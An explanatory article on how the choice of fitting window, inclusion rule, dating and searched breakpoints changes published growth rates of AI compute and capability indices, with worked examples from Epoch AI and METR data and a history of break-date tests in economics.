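# How fitting windows and breakpoints affect estimates of AI scaling trends

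## What growth rates, fitting windows and breakpoints are

A growth rate summarizes AI progress in one number. To calculate it, a researcher plots a figure for each AI model, such as the amount of computation used to train it or its score across many tests, against the model's release date and fits a line through the points. The slope of the line is the growth rate. For example, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to the November 2026 entries in *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI.

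The slope depends on the data and on the analyst's choice of fitting window and breakpoints. The fitting window is the range of dates whose data points are included in the fit. A breakpoint is a date at which the analyst allows the trend to change. Analysts who claim that AI progress has sped up usually divide the slope after a breakpoint by the slope before it. The result is called the slope ratio, and a ratio of 2 means that progress is twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

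The choice of breakpoint can more than double an estimate. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (the document of test results that a developer releases with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in it that its progress had sped up by between 1.86x and 4.3x, depending on which of three breakpoints it used. The company was trying to judge whether AI was already doubling the pace of its own development, and the raw estimates fell on both sides of 2x. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later used data from more models and estimated the speed-up since October 2025 at 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

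### The quantities that researchers track

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, the usual estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The data notes to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* apply this formula to DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the main training run. As of May 2025, Epoch put the growth of frontier training compute at 4.5x a year, according to *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025).

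**Dataset size** is the number of tokens in the training text. Training compute depends partly on dataset size, but a developer can use more compute without adding data by training on the same text several times. GPT-2 (2019) had a dataset of roughly 11 billion tokens, and Epoch AI assumes about 20 passes through it when estimating the compute.

The **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** gives each model a single score. It combines benchmarks because any one of them can track progress only for a limited time, since weak models all score near 0% on it and strong ones near 100%. Epoch AI assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and estimates all these values together. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The scale is arbitrary because Epoch AI set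 Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so a slope in points per year is meaningful only when compared with another slope on the same scale. The Mythos Preview figures come from Anthropic's own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and whose scores are not comparable with the public ones.

The **time horizon** expresses capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success rate against task length for each model. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. It was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Estimates for newer models are less precise because these models solve most of the long tasks too. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an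 interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

**Pretraining loss** measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, after the first and largest phase of training. Lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that on the company's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and recent OpenAI models are below 0.8. The loss cannot reach zero, because no model could predict the text perfectly. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and as models approach it, the same gain in ability will lower the loss by less.

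### From a slope to a doubling time

Training compute and time horizons grow by multiplication. On an ordinary axis, a quantity that grows 4x a year looks nearly flat and then rises steeply at the end, so every such series seems to have just accelerated. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Steady percentage growth then appears as a straight line, and a bend in the line means that the percentage growth rate has changed.

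Let Q be the quantity, y = log₁₀ Q, and t the time in years. If the line fitted to y against t has slope b, then Q multiplies by m = 10ᵇ every year. The doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log m, so m = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time).

| Yearly multiple | Doubling time | Slope b (powers of ten a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| 3.3x | 7 months | 0.52 |
| 4x | 6 months | 0.60 |
| 4.5x | 5.5 months | 0.65 |
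| 10.8x | 3.5 months | 1.03 |

Two data points are enough for a rough check of a published growth rate. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annualized rate of about $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It grew about 92-fold in a little over three years, or 4.3x a year, which is close to the published 4x.

Yearly multiples are a poor way to compare speeds, though. METR's original estimate had time horizons doubling every 7 months, or about 3.3x a year. For models from 2024 and 2025, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling about every 3.5 months, or roughly 10x a year. The multiple has tripled, but the slope has only doubled, and the slope is what enters a slope ratio. (Pretraining loss is already a logarithm, and the ECI is linear by construction, so analysts usually fit both as they stand. A slope on the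 ECI is a number of points a year and has no doubling time.)

### How least squares draws the line

Real points scatter, so no line passes through all of them. Least squares measures the vertical distance from each point to a candidate line, squares those distances and adds them up. The best line is the one with the smallest total. Its slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the dates and of the values. The factor (tᵢ − t̄) gives a point more pull the further it lies from the middle of the window. The first and last models in a dataset can therefore move the slope a great deal, and a change of window is a change in exactly those points.

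The ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 show how the choice of window can change a growth rate. Ten of them belong to record-setting "non-reasoning" models, which were not trained to work through a long chain of steps before answering, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A least-squares line through all ten rises 6.4 points a year. Starting the window in February 2024 removes only GPT-4 but raises the slope to 10.8 points a year. The slope rises because the shorter window leaves out almost twelve months in which the record barely moved, from GPT-4's 126.2 to the 126.5 scored by Claude 3 Opus, the next model to beat it.

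Both slopes are calculated correctly. Epoch AI starts at GPT-4 because it judges GPT-4 to be the first frontier model in the data, which is a sensible reason. But a reader who sees only "6 points a year" can't tell that a single model lowers the figure.

### Three ways to model a trend

Most published claims rest on one of three trend models. The simplest is a single line:

y = a + bt

Here a is the level at the start, when t = 0, and b is the growth rate, which never changes.

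The next model adds a bend:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ)

The breakpoint is τ (tau). The term max(0, t − τ) is zero until that date and afterwards equals the number of years since then, so c is the change in slope. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it, and the slope ratio is (b + c) ÷ b. Statisticians also call this a hinge because the two segments meet at τ.

Epoch AI fitted a hinge to 17 frontier models released between December 2021 and December 2025, each of which had the highest ECI score to date when it was released. It tried 5,000 candidate dates for τ and kept the one with the smallest squared error, April 8, 2024. This makes it a searched breakpoint rather than one the analyst fixes beforehand for an outside reason. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, so c is about 7.1 and the slope ratio 1.85.

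A hinge has no way to represent a sudden jump. If a new technique lifts every later model by a fixed amount, the hinge can only absorb the lift as extra slope. Two separate lines can represent it:

y = a₁ + b₁t before τ, and y = a₂ + b₂t from τ onward

Each line has its own level and slope. The jump is the gap between the lines at the breakpoint, (a₂ + b₂τ) − (a₁ + b₁τ). If b₁ and b₂ are equal but the jump is not zero, the series has a level shift, which is a one-off gain with no lasting change in growth rate.

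Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a variant of this model that fits one line to reasoning models and another to the rest, because for some months developers released both kinds. In the September 2026 data from Epoch AI, the reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line rises 6. The reasoning line also starts higher, at 137.3 on September 12, 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. The non-reasoning line is at about 132.6 on that date, and the gap is equal to almost nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

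### Comparing trend models, and measuring the doubt

A trend model with more parameters fits the data at least as well as any simpler model it contains. The hinge becomes a single line when c = 0, so its best fit can't have a larger error than the single line's. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* gave the extreme case, in which the extra parameter is used to fit the last data point exactly. A smaller error is therefore not evidence of a break unless the comparison accounts for the extra parameter.

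AIC and BIC (the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria) are two such charges. For a least-squares fit with n points, k parameters and a sum of squared errors RSS, leaving out constants,

AIC = n·ln(RSS ÷ n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS ÷ n) + k·ln n

Lower scores are better under both AIC and BIC. The first term gets smaller as the fit improves, and the second adds a penalty for each parameter, which for 17 points is 2 under AIC and about 2.8 under BIC. Epoch AI got an AIC of 48.8 for the single line and 43.6 for the hinge, and a BIC of 50.4 for the line and 47.0 for the hinge. The AIC scores imply that the hinge removed about two-fifths of the squared error, enough to outweigh the penalty for its two additional parameters under either rule, though by a smaller margin under BIC. Both scores count τ as one ordinary parameter, so the penalty is too small for a search over thousands of dates.

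Neither score shows how far off the slopes themselves might be. Analysts often estimate this with the bootstrap. They draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the original, putting each point back after drawing it, so that some points appear more than once and others not at all. They then refit the trend, repeat the process hundreds or thousands of times, and use the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90% intervals from this method run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. The data therefore support an acceleration, but they are compatible with anything from a modest increase in the slope to a tripling, and they place the breakpoint only within a span of about a year and a half.

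The uncertainty that a bootstrap interval covers depends on what the analyst resamples. Kwa and colleagues resampled tasks and attempts at tasks, so their interval covers chance in which tasks were in the suite. Epoch AI resampled models, which covers chance in which models existed. A bootstrap alone does not vary the fitting window or the trend model, so an interval can be narrow even when another starting date would change the slope. Epoch AI separately checked one alternative window and found that leaving out models from before 2023 did not substantially change its conclusions.

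## Recording which models and measurements a growth rate rests on

Before fitting a line, an analyst decides which models to include, what date to give each one, what vertical scale to use, how to handle unmeasured models, and how far to trust the measurements at either end of the window. Some of these decisions change a growth rate by more than the width of its published interval. Anyone checking a rate should write down these decisions before refitting.

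### The inclusion rule

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* applies several inclusion rules to one database, so differences in its results come from the rules.

| Models included | Window | Growth in training compute | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x a year | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Top 10 by compute at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x a year | 4.9x to 5.7x |
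| Outliers above a moving threshold | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7x a year | 3.4x to 4.0x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x a year | 7.4x to 12.2x |

Epoch AI intended both the top-10 rule and the threshold to identify frontier models, yet the intervals for the two growth rates don't overlap. Compounded over ten years, the difference between the rates becomes a factor of about 36. The growth rate for language models is high partly because they started small and caught up with the rest of the field around 2020.

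The general problem is selection on the outcome. A least-squares line assumes that the points at every date scatter above and below the trend. When compute is on the vertical axis, choosing models by compute removes points from one side of the trend, whereas choosing them by release date does not affect the scatter.

Including only models above a fixed compute threshold can make growth look slower than it is. Epoch AI labels models "large-scale" if their training took more than 10²³ operations. Suppose typical training compute starts at 10²² operations and grows 4x a year, and individual models scatter around it with a standard deviation of one power of ten. At the start, only unusually large models clear the threshold, and their average on the log scale is about 10²³·⁵. Four years later, most models clear it, and the average is about 10²⁴·⁶. A line through these averages gives a growth rate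 of only 1.8x a year.

Epoch AI's older rule let the threshold move. It kept models at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of a two-year period. But every model in the period affects that average, so a batch of small models added to the database shifts the bar for the large ones. (Extreme outliers shift it too, and two AlphaGo systems are enough to change where the compute trend appears to slow.)

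The top-10 rule excludes every model below tenth place, but the exact cut-off hardly affects the estimate. Any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gives a growth rate between 5.15x and 5.44x, and a separate Epoch AI analysis of what drives compute growth also found no significant difference between the top 5, 10 and 15. However, the rule becomes stricter as the database fills up. When there are few models, the top ten includes nearly all of them, but a smaller share qualifies as more are added. Epoch AI lists 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018, against 1,801 and 536 since. The stricter filter raises the slope, which probably explains part of the gap between 5.3x and 4.1x.

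"All notable models" is not a neutral sample either. In the 2024 analysis, a model could qualify with 1,000 citations. The current threshold is 5,000, which recent models have had little time to reach, but a model can also qualify if its training cost at least $1 million or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, whichever is greater. Cost depends heavily on compute, so this criterion selects on the outcome as well. The meaning of "frontier" has also changed, since one version of Epoch AI's data page defines it as the top 5 models by compute.

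Grouping models also determines which ones each growth rate rests on. For its two-line ECI trend, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. This excludes Kimi K2 (July 2025) from the non-reasoning trend, even though its reasoning version came out separately four months later. Kimi K2's score of 140.6 would have been a new non-reasoning record, and adding it raises the non-reasoning slope from 6.4 to 7.0 points a year. Including unreleased models can also change a trend. According to the website Globaia, METR's trend figure for Anthropic is higher than the company's own mainly because it includes newer unreleased models.

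### Why frontier points need care

Most capability trends use only frontier points, the models that beat every earlier one. The highest score so far never falls, and measurement error can raise it even if the models do not improve. Suppose all models have the same ability and their measured scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is in the range of recent ECI scores. The highest score will then average 2.3 points above the true level after ten models and 3.8 points above it after a hundred. About five of the hundred will have set a record, and a line fitted through those five will slope upward. Real progress of 14 points a year is much larger than this bias over several years, but not over a few months with many releases.

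The rule also discards models that fall short by trivial amounts. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, GPT-5.1 scored 150.25 and missed the frontier because GPT-5 Pro held the record at 150.33. That gap of 0.08 points is much smaller than the interval for GPT-5.1's score, which runs from 148.8 to 152.0. METR warns that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% above the previous best, but a frontier-only dataset includes or excludes models on that basis.

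The errors of frontier points are not independent. If luck inflates a record-holder's score, the next model has to beat the inflated score to join the frontier, and models that beat only the true score are excluded. The next frontier point is then more likely to have an inflated score too. The AIC and BIC formulas and the simple bootstrap treat the errors as independent, so they misstate how much evidence the points contain.

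A frontier-only fit includes only models that set a record, so a stall doesn't affect it until the next record. Epoch AI's data include 20 models released between June 10 and August 13, 2026. None beat the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored on June 9, so the fit leaves them all out, although the extended trend line had reached 164.5 by August 13.

### Four ways to prepare the same scores

To check whether such problems drove its results, Epoch AI prepared each capability series in four ways before comparing eight candidate curves.

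The default, **state of the art on release**, keeps only models that set a record when they were released. **Named releases** keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. This removes most of the selection on the outcome, since disappointing flagship models stay in, but some remains because a developer can save a new version number for a model that does well.

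The other two methods give every day a value. **Daily maximum** uses the best score available on that day, so a long stall counts as a long flat stretch and a burst of releases in one month gets only one month's weight. With this method, more frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose that laboratories improve steadily by 14 points a year. If they release one model a year, the best public model is on average 7 points behind what they could release, but if they switch to a release every two months, the average lag falls to about 1.2 points. The switch therefore adds almost 6 points to the rise in the best public score, on top of the laboratories' steady improvement.

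**Daily interpolated** deals with this by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. Its value for each day between records therefore depends on a model that did not exist yet, and it gives no values for the days after the latest record.

Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four methods. The slope for reasoning models is also stable in the September 2026 data. It is 14.2 points a year using the record-setters, 14.7 using the daily maximum up to June 9, and 13.9 using daily interpolation. But the daily methods turn 13 models into more than 600 data points, and any test that treats those points as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty.

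### The date of each model

Dates can be wrong or ambiguous. According to the *Epoch Database Guide*, Epoch AI enters the 15th when it knows only the month of a release, and July 1 when it knows only the year. If only the year is known, a model released in early January is dated about six months too late. When compute grows 4x a year, that is equivalent to a twofold error in compute.

Models with several versions cause more trouble. Epoch AI's December 2025 data list one Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored at 132.3 and dated May 24, 2024. The September 2026 data list two versions, a May version that scores 127.2 and a September version that scores 132.7. The older table therefore appears to have combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date.

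The dating error placed Gemini 1.5 Pro four months too early, less than seven weeks after the searched breakpoint of April 8, 2024, and pushed Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0, June 2024) off the frontier. Putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet back in place of Gemini 1.5 Pro and refitting the hinge moves the breakpoint to mid-May and raises the slope ratio from 1.85 to about 2.0. The acceleration remains after the correction, but changing one date shifted the ratio by more than 0.1.

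### The vertical scale

Ability, unlike compute, has no natural unit. Benchmarks can rank models, but a growth rate also requires that equal steps on the scale stand for equal gains in ability. Epoch AI says that the ECI meets this condition, at least in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

The distances between models on this scale depend on the assumption that every benchmark's S-curve has the same basic shape. If the true shapes differ, the scores can still rank the models but no longer fix those distances. If f converts this scale to another that keeps the models in the same order, the slope on the new scale is f′(y) times the old slope, so the slope ratio is multiplied by f′(y after) ÷ f′(y before). The benchmark scores alone can't rule out a scale that counts a point at the top as 0.54 of a point at the bottom, which would reduce the slope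 ratio from 1.85 to 1.

How large a gain in time horizon looks depends on the scale used. METR estimates time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That increase of about 7 hours is larger than all earlier progress, but it is a little more than one doubling.

Steady progress could also look like a bend in the trend if newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones do. Designers write tests that separate the models available at the time, and since 2024 many new tests have covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of reasoning models. The ECI's steepness values should correct for sharper benchmarks, but only if the S-curve assumption holds.

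METR's estimated trend changed when it enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which makes the slope 26% steeper. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The set of models also changed slightly, but METR attributes the changes in the estimates mainly to the tasks and random noise.

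The best reply to both objections is that several measures accelerate together. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four it examined: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no external tools. That index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily miss an acceleration.

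This agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk in one formula produced the acceleration. It is weaker evidence that the choice of tests didn't produce it, because all three measures that show the acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, and both the ECI and the mathematics index use results collected by Epoch AI.

A cleaner test would compare reasoning and non-reasoning models over the same range of scores, so that any stretching of the scale would affect both groups equally. This is barely possible with the ECI data, because the non-reasoning records end at 137.6 and the reasoning records begin at 136.6.

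### Models and scores that are missing

Some models never enter the dataset. The ECI excludes models with fewer than four benchmark results. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the new suite. Some of the rest were no longer available, and METR left out others because they had been far from the frontier at release, which is again selection on the outcome. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no estimate for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 Pro had set an ECI record in April.

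Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases to its compute database within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Until those are added, the newest data comes mostly from prominent models, which tend to be large, so a trend line fitted to all notable models may be too high at its recent end.

Scores also change after publication. Epoch AI fits all ECI scores jointly, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. For example, o3-pro's score was 148.75 in the December 2025 data and 147.51 in the September 2026 data. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian method. A growth rate therefore depends on when the data were downloaded, so the download date is worth recording.

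### Measurement error at the ends of the window

The first and last points affect the slope most and are often the least certain. The ECI is least reliable for the earliest models. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021 and the first frontier point in the hinge fit, scores 104, with an interval from 82 to 110. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* advises caution with all ECI estimates from before 2023.

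Time-horizon estimates are least reliable for the newest models. METR's suite has no tasks that take a person more than 30 hours, so it has few tasks longer than the length at which these models succeed half the time, though it has plenty on both sides of that point for mid-range models. The newest models' estimates therefore depend more on the assumed shape of the success curve, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now marks every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

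METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested how far the 12-hour estimate for this model depends on particular choices:

- **Easy tasks:** Changing the data so that the model succeeds at every task under 15 minutes lowers its time horizon to 9 hours, even though the altered record is better. A few failures on easy tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow, and a shallow curve crosses 50% later.
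- **Public tasks:** Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models move by only 5–10%. The drop comes almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning research tasks.
- **Task lengths:** METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more and estimated the rest. The longest tasks are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data usually are. A rough correction lowers the time horizon by 25–40%, with great uncertainty.

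METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. Most of the alternatives METR tried lower the 50% time horizons of recent models and have less effect on older ones, so they would flatten the latest part of the trend.

How much this matters depends on the window. With n evenly spaced models over T years, moving the last one by δ changes the least-squares slope by

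(δ ÷ T) × 6(n − 1) ÷ (n(n + 1))

Leaving out the public tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon by 0.74 doublings. If it is the last of ten models over two years, the fitted slope falls by 0.18 doublings a year, about 5% of METR's recent rate of 3.4. If it is the last of five models over six months, the slope falls by 1.2 doublings a year, or about a third of that rate. This error therefore most affects claims that progress sped up in the past few months.

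Longer tasks would help, as *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* argues. METR replies there that it is working on them, but that one new set of tasks, built with Epoch AI, seems to have become partly saturated during development.

### A form for any claim

The right-hand column fills in the form for Epoch AI's claim that ECI growth nearly doubled in April 2024.

| Entry | What to write down | Example |
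|---|---|---|
| Claim | Growth rate or slope ratio, with its interval | 8.3, then 15.5 points a year; ratio 1.85 (1.3 to 3.1) |
| Data version | Source and download date | ECI scores from December 2025, since revised |
| Inclusion rule | Exact wording, and whether it uses the plotted quantity | Record-setters only (17 models), so yes |
| Near misses | Models just outside the rule, and by how much | GPT-5.1, by 0.08 points |
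| Groups | How the analyst sorted the models, if at all | None |
| Weighting | One point per release, per record or per day | One per record |
| Dates | Which event the date refers to, and any doubtful cases | Release; Gemini 1.5 Pro probably four months early |
| Vertical scale | The unit, and what makes its steps equal | ECI points; S-curves of one shape |
| Missing data | Which models have no measurement, and why | Models with fewer than four benchmark results |
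| Error at the start | Interval of the first point | Gopher: 104 (82 to 110) |
| Error at the end | Interval of the last point, and distance from any ceiling | Gemini 3 Pro: 154 (152 to 158); the index has no maximum |
| Fitting window | First and last dates, and the reason for them | December 2021 to December 2025; Epoch AI extended the data back to track changes better |
| Breakpoint | Date, and whether the analyst fixed it or searched for it | April 8, 2024; searched over 5,000 dates |
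| Trend model | Single line, hinge or separate lines | Hinge |

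## Why a breakpoint chosen from the data exaggerates a trend shift

An analyst who picks the breakpoint with the best fit will usually get different slopes on either side of it, even if the trend never changed. If the trend did change, searching for the breakpoint tends to make the change look bigger than it was. The analyst calculates the slopes as though the date had been fixed in advance, but chose that date because the data on either side looked different.

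### How a search turns noise into a shift

Suppose a capability index rises by exactly 10 points a year, developers release one model a quarter for three years, and measurement error adds or subtracts 2 points at random. Twelve coin tosses can stand in for the errors. One possible set of tosses puts the models above (+) or below (−) the true line in this order:

+ − + + + − − − − + + +

A single line fitted to the twelve scores rises 10.1 points a year, which is almost exactly the true rate. But the errors come in runs, as random errors often do. Four of the first five models are above the line, the next four are below it, and the last three are above it again.

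An analyst who suspects an acceleration fits a hinge at each model's date, from the second to the eleventh, and keeps the date with the smallest squared error. The best fit puts the hinge at the eighth model, near the end of the low run. The errors drift downward before that date, which lowers the fitted slope to 8.0 points a year, and upward after it, which raises the slope to 14.5. The later slope is 1.8 times the earlier one, although the true slope is the same throughout.

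The usual significance test makes this worse. It uses the F statistic, which compares the squared error that the bend removes with the squared error that is left. For a hinge at a given date,

F = (RSS of the line − RSS of the hinge) ÷ (RSS of the hinge ÷ (n − 3))

where RSS is again the sum of squared errors and n the number of points. Here F is 6.4. With twelve points and a date fixed beforehand, chance alone pushes F above 5.1 only 5% of the time, so the shift looks statistically significant. An analyst who had committed to the midpoint of the series would have got an F of 3.8 and raised no alarm. Once the search is taken into account, about 15% of steady series like this one have an F of 6.4 or more at some date.

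Choosing the breakpoint from the data also exaggerates the estimated size of the shift. If an analyst had five independent estimates of a slope change when the true change is zero, the largest in magnitude would on average be about twice as far from zero as a single estimate.

### How many chances a search gives

When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With twenty, it is 64%.

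Tests at different candidate breakpoints are not independent, however. Moving a breakpoint from one model to the next leaves nearly all the data on the same side as before, so the F statistics at neighbouring dates are almost equal. Treating the tests as independent therefore overstates the risk of a false alarm, sometimes by a lot. In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1988) tested for a break at 154 dates in artificial data that contained none. If those tests had been independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would have been 99.96%. The actual rate was 65% or 72%, depending on how Christiano generated the data, which is what 20 to 25 independent tests would produce.

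The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy for multiple tests, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 154 overlapping dates, it would require a level of 0.03% at each date, which is much too strict.

The false-alarm rate depends mainly on the length of the span the analyst searches. When Christiano confined the search to the 24 quarters from 1973 to 1978, the rate fell to between 17% and 20%, equivalent to about four independent tests. Trying more dates within the same span raises it only slightly, so the 5,000 candidates in Epoch AI's search for its April 2024 ECI breakpoint inflate the rate less than their number suggests.

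### The Chow test and the sup-F test

The standard test for a break at a known date is the Chow test, which Gregory Chow described in 1960. The analyst fits one line to all the data, then separate lines before and after the date, and calculates an F statistic from the reduction in squared error. The F statistic adjusts for two extra parameters, because both the level and the slope can change.

Hansen (1992) explains why the Chow test is invalid when the break date comes from a search. If there was no break, the break date doesn't refer to anything, and the usual theory doesn't cover a parameter that exists only when the hypothesis of no change is false. An analyst who looks at a plot before choosing the date has the same problem as one who runs a computer search, because the choice still depends on the data.

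The obvious alternative is to calculate F at every date and take the largest. Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960, but for about thirty years nobody had worked out how large the biggest F tends to be when nothing has changed. Donald Andrews published a table of thresholds in 1993, and the procedure is now known as the sup-F test ("sup" is short for supremum, or largest value). Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, replaced the table with one based on ten times as many simulations, after a reader found an error in the thresholds for eight parameters. These are the corrected 5% thresholds when one parameter may change:

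| Dates searched | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A single date at the midpoint | 3.79 |
| Middle 10% of the data | 5.65 |
| Middle 40% | 7.47 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 |

Analysts usually search for a break within the middle 70% of the data, and they then need an F of 8.68 to claim one at the 5% level. If the date had been fixed beforehand, the same F would have a p-value of about 0.3%, which is the chance of a result at least this strong if nothing changed. Even searching only the middle tenth of the data raises the threshold by half compared with a fixed date.

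When two parameters may change, the threshold is 5.97 if the test considers a single date and 11.72 if it searches the middle 70% of the sample. Dividing these thresholds by two makes them comparable with an ordinary F statistic, because Andrews's scale multiplies F by the number of parameters that may change.

The analyst excludes the ends of the data from the breakpoint search because a line through three or four points can fit them almost perfectly by luck. But most claims about AI acceleration concern the end of the data. In a four-year window with evenly spaced models, excluding the last 15% rules out any breakpoint in the latest seven months. Chow had a second test for a change that affects only a few observations, but it assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed, as Andrews (2003) points out in *End‐of‐Sample Instability Tests*. Andrews developed tests for periods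 of change as short as one observation. These tests can show that the newest points don't fit the old trend, but a handful of points is still too few to estimate a new slope precisely.

### What changes with a time trend or autocorrelated errors

Andrews's thresholds are for regressions whose explanatory variables have no trend. In a growth-rate fit, the explanatory variable is the date, which is itself a trend, and Hansen warns that a different theory applies in that case.

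For a hinge, this actually makes the threshold lower. The two segments have to meet, so F changes smoothly as the breakpoint moves, and the search gets fewer separate chances to catch a lucky run. If the errors are independent and the models evenly spaced, a search over the middle 70% of a large dataset needs an F of only about 6.4. Using 8.68 would be too strict. (With a dozen points the threshold is higher than 6.4, which is why the coin-toss example falls short of significance.)

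Autocorrelated errors make false alarms more common. Errors are autocorrelated when a high one tends to follow a high one, which creates longer runs that a breakpoint search can mistake for a trend shift. If half of each error carries over into the next, an ordinary F test on a long series raises a false alarm about 26% of the time instead of 5%, even at a date fixed beforehand. Searching for the date raises that rate further. Frontier points are likely to have autocorrelated errors.

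With both complications present, no published table of critical values is reliable, so it is better to simulate the threshold. The analyst fits a single trend, generates a thousand or more artificial datasets from it with similar errors and no break, and runs the same breakpoint search on each. The threshold is the value that the largest F exceeds in only 5% of these datasets. Christiano did this for American output, and the result undermined a finding that many economists had accepted.

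### How economists learned to distrust their break dates

The finding concerned whether recessions permanently lower output. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser had studied 14 American economic series and concluded that 13 had a unit root, meaning that the effects of shocks never fade. If output has a unit root, a recession lowers its whole future path. The alternative is that output returns to a steady trend after each shock.

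Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, argued that two rare events had distorted the results of unit root tests. Perron allowed the level of the Nelson–Plosser series to drop at the 1929 crash, and the slope of postwar output to change at the 1973 oil shock. With those breaks included, Perron rejected the unit root in 11 of the 14 series and in postwar output. On this account, only the crash and the oil shock had lasting effects.

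Perron stated that this depends on accepting that the two events came from outside the process being modelled. Their dates are not arbitrary, but Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992) object in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses* that a break at the oil shock seems natural precisely because everybody knows that slower growth followed it. Many other big events have happened since the war, such as the 1964 tax cut and the financial deregulation of the 1980s, and an economist who had never seen the output data would have had little reason to single out 1973.

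Christiano measured how much choosing a break date from the data matters, using quarterly US output from 1948 to 1987. The textbook 5% threshold for a change in level and slope was an F-statistic of 3.1. In simulated data without a break, the threshold was 5.5 for a fixed date in the middle of the sample. The textbook figure was too low because output is so persistent, even though Christiano's regression included the previous two quarters' output. Searching over all the dates raised the threshold to 10.2. An analyst who searched for the best date and then applied the textbook threshold would have falsely found a break in 98% of the simulated histories.

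The largest F-statistic in the real data was 6.14, for a break at the start of 1950. In the simulations, its p-value was 0.5% when the date was treated as given, which most economists would have called decisive, but just over 40% when the search for the date was taken into account. These figures assume that output returns to its trend after a shock. If shocks never fade, the p-value after the search is around 70%.

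The evidence for a 1973 break was no stronger. Its F-statistic of 3.17 barely passed the textbook threshold, with a p-value of 4.5%. The p-value would be between 40% and 60% if an economist had picked the date from 1973 to 1978, and between 60% and 75% if they had picked it from the whole of the 1970s. Christiano admits that nobody can say which of these figures is right, because a researcher may have looked at only a few dates but on the advice of a colleague who had looked at all of them.

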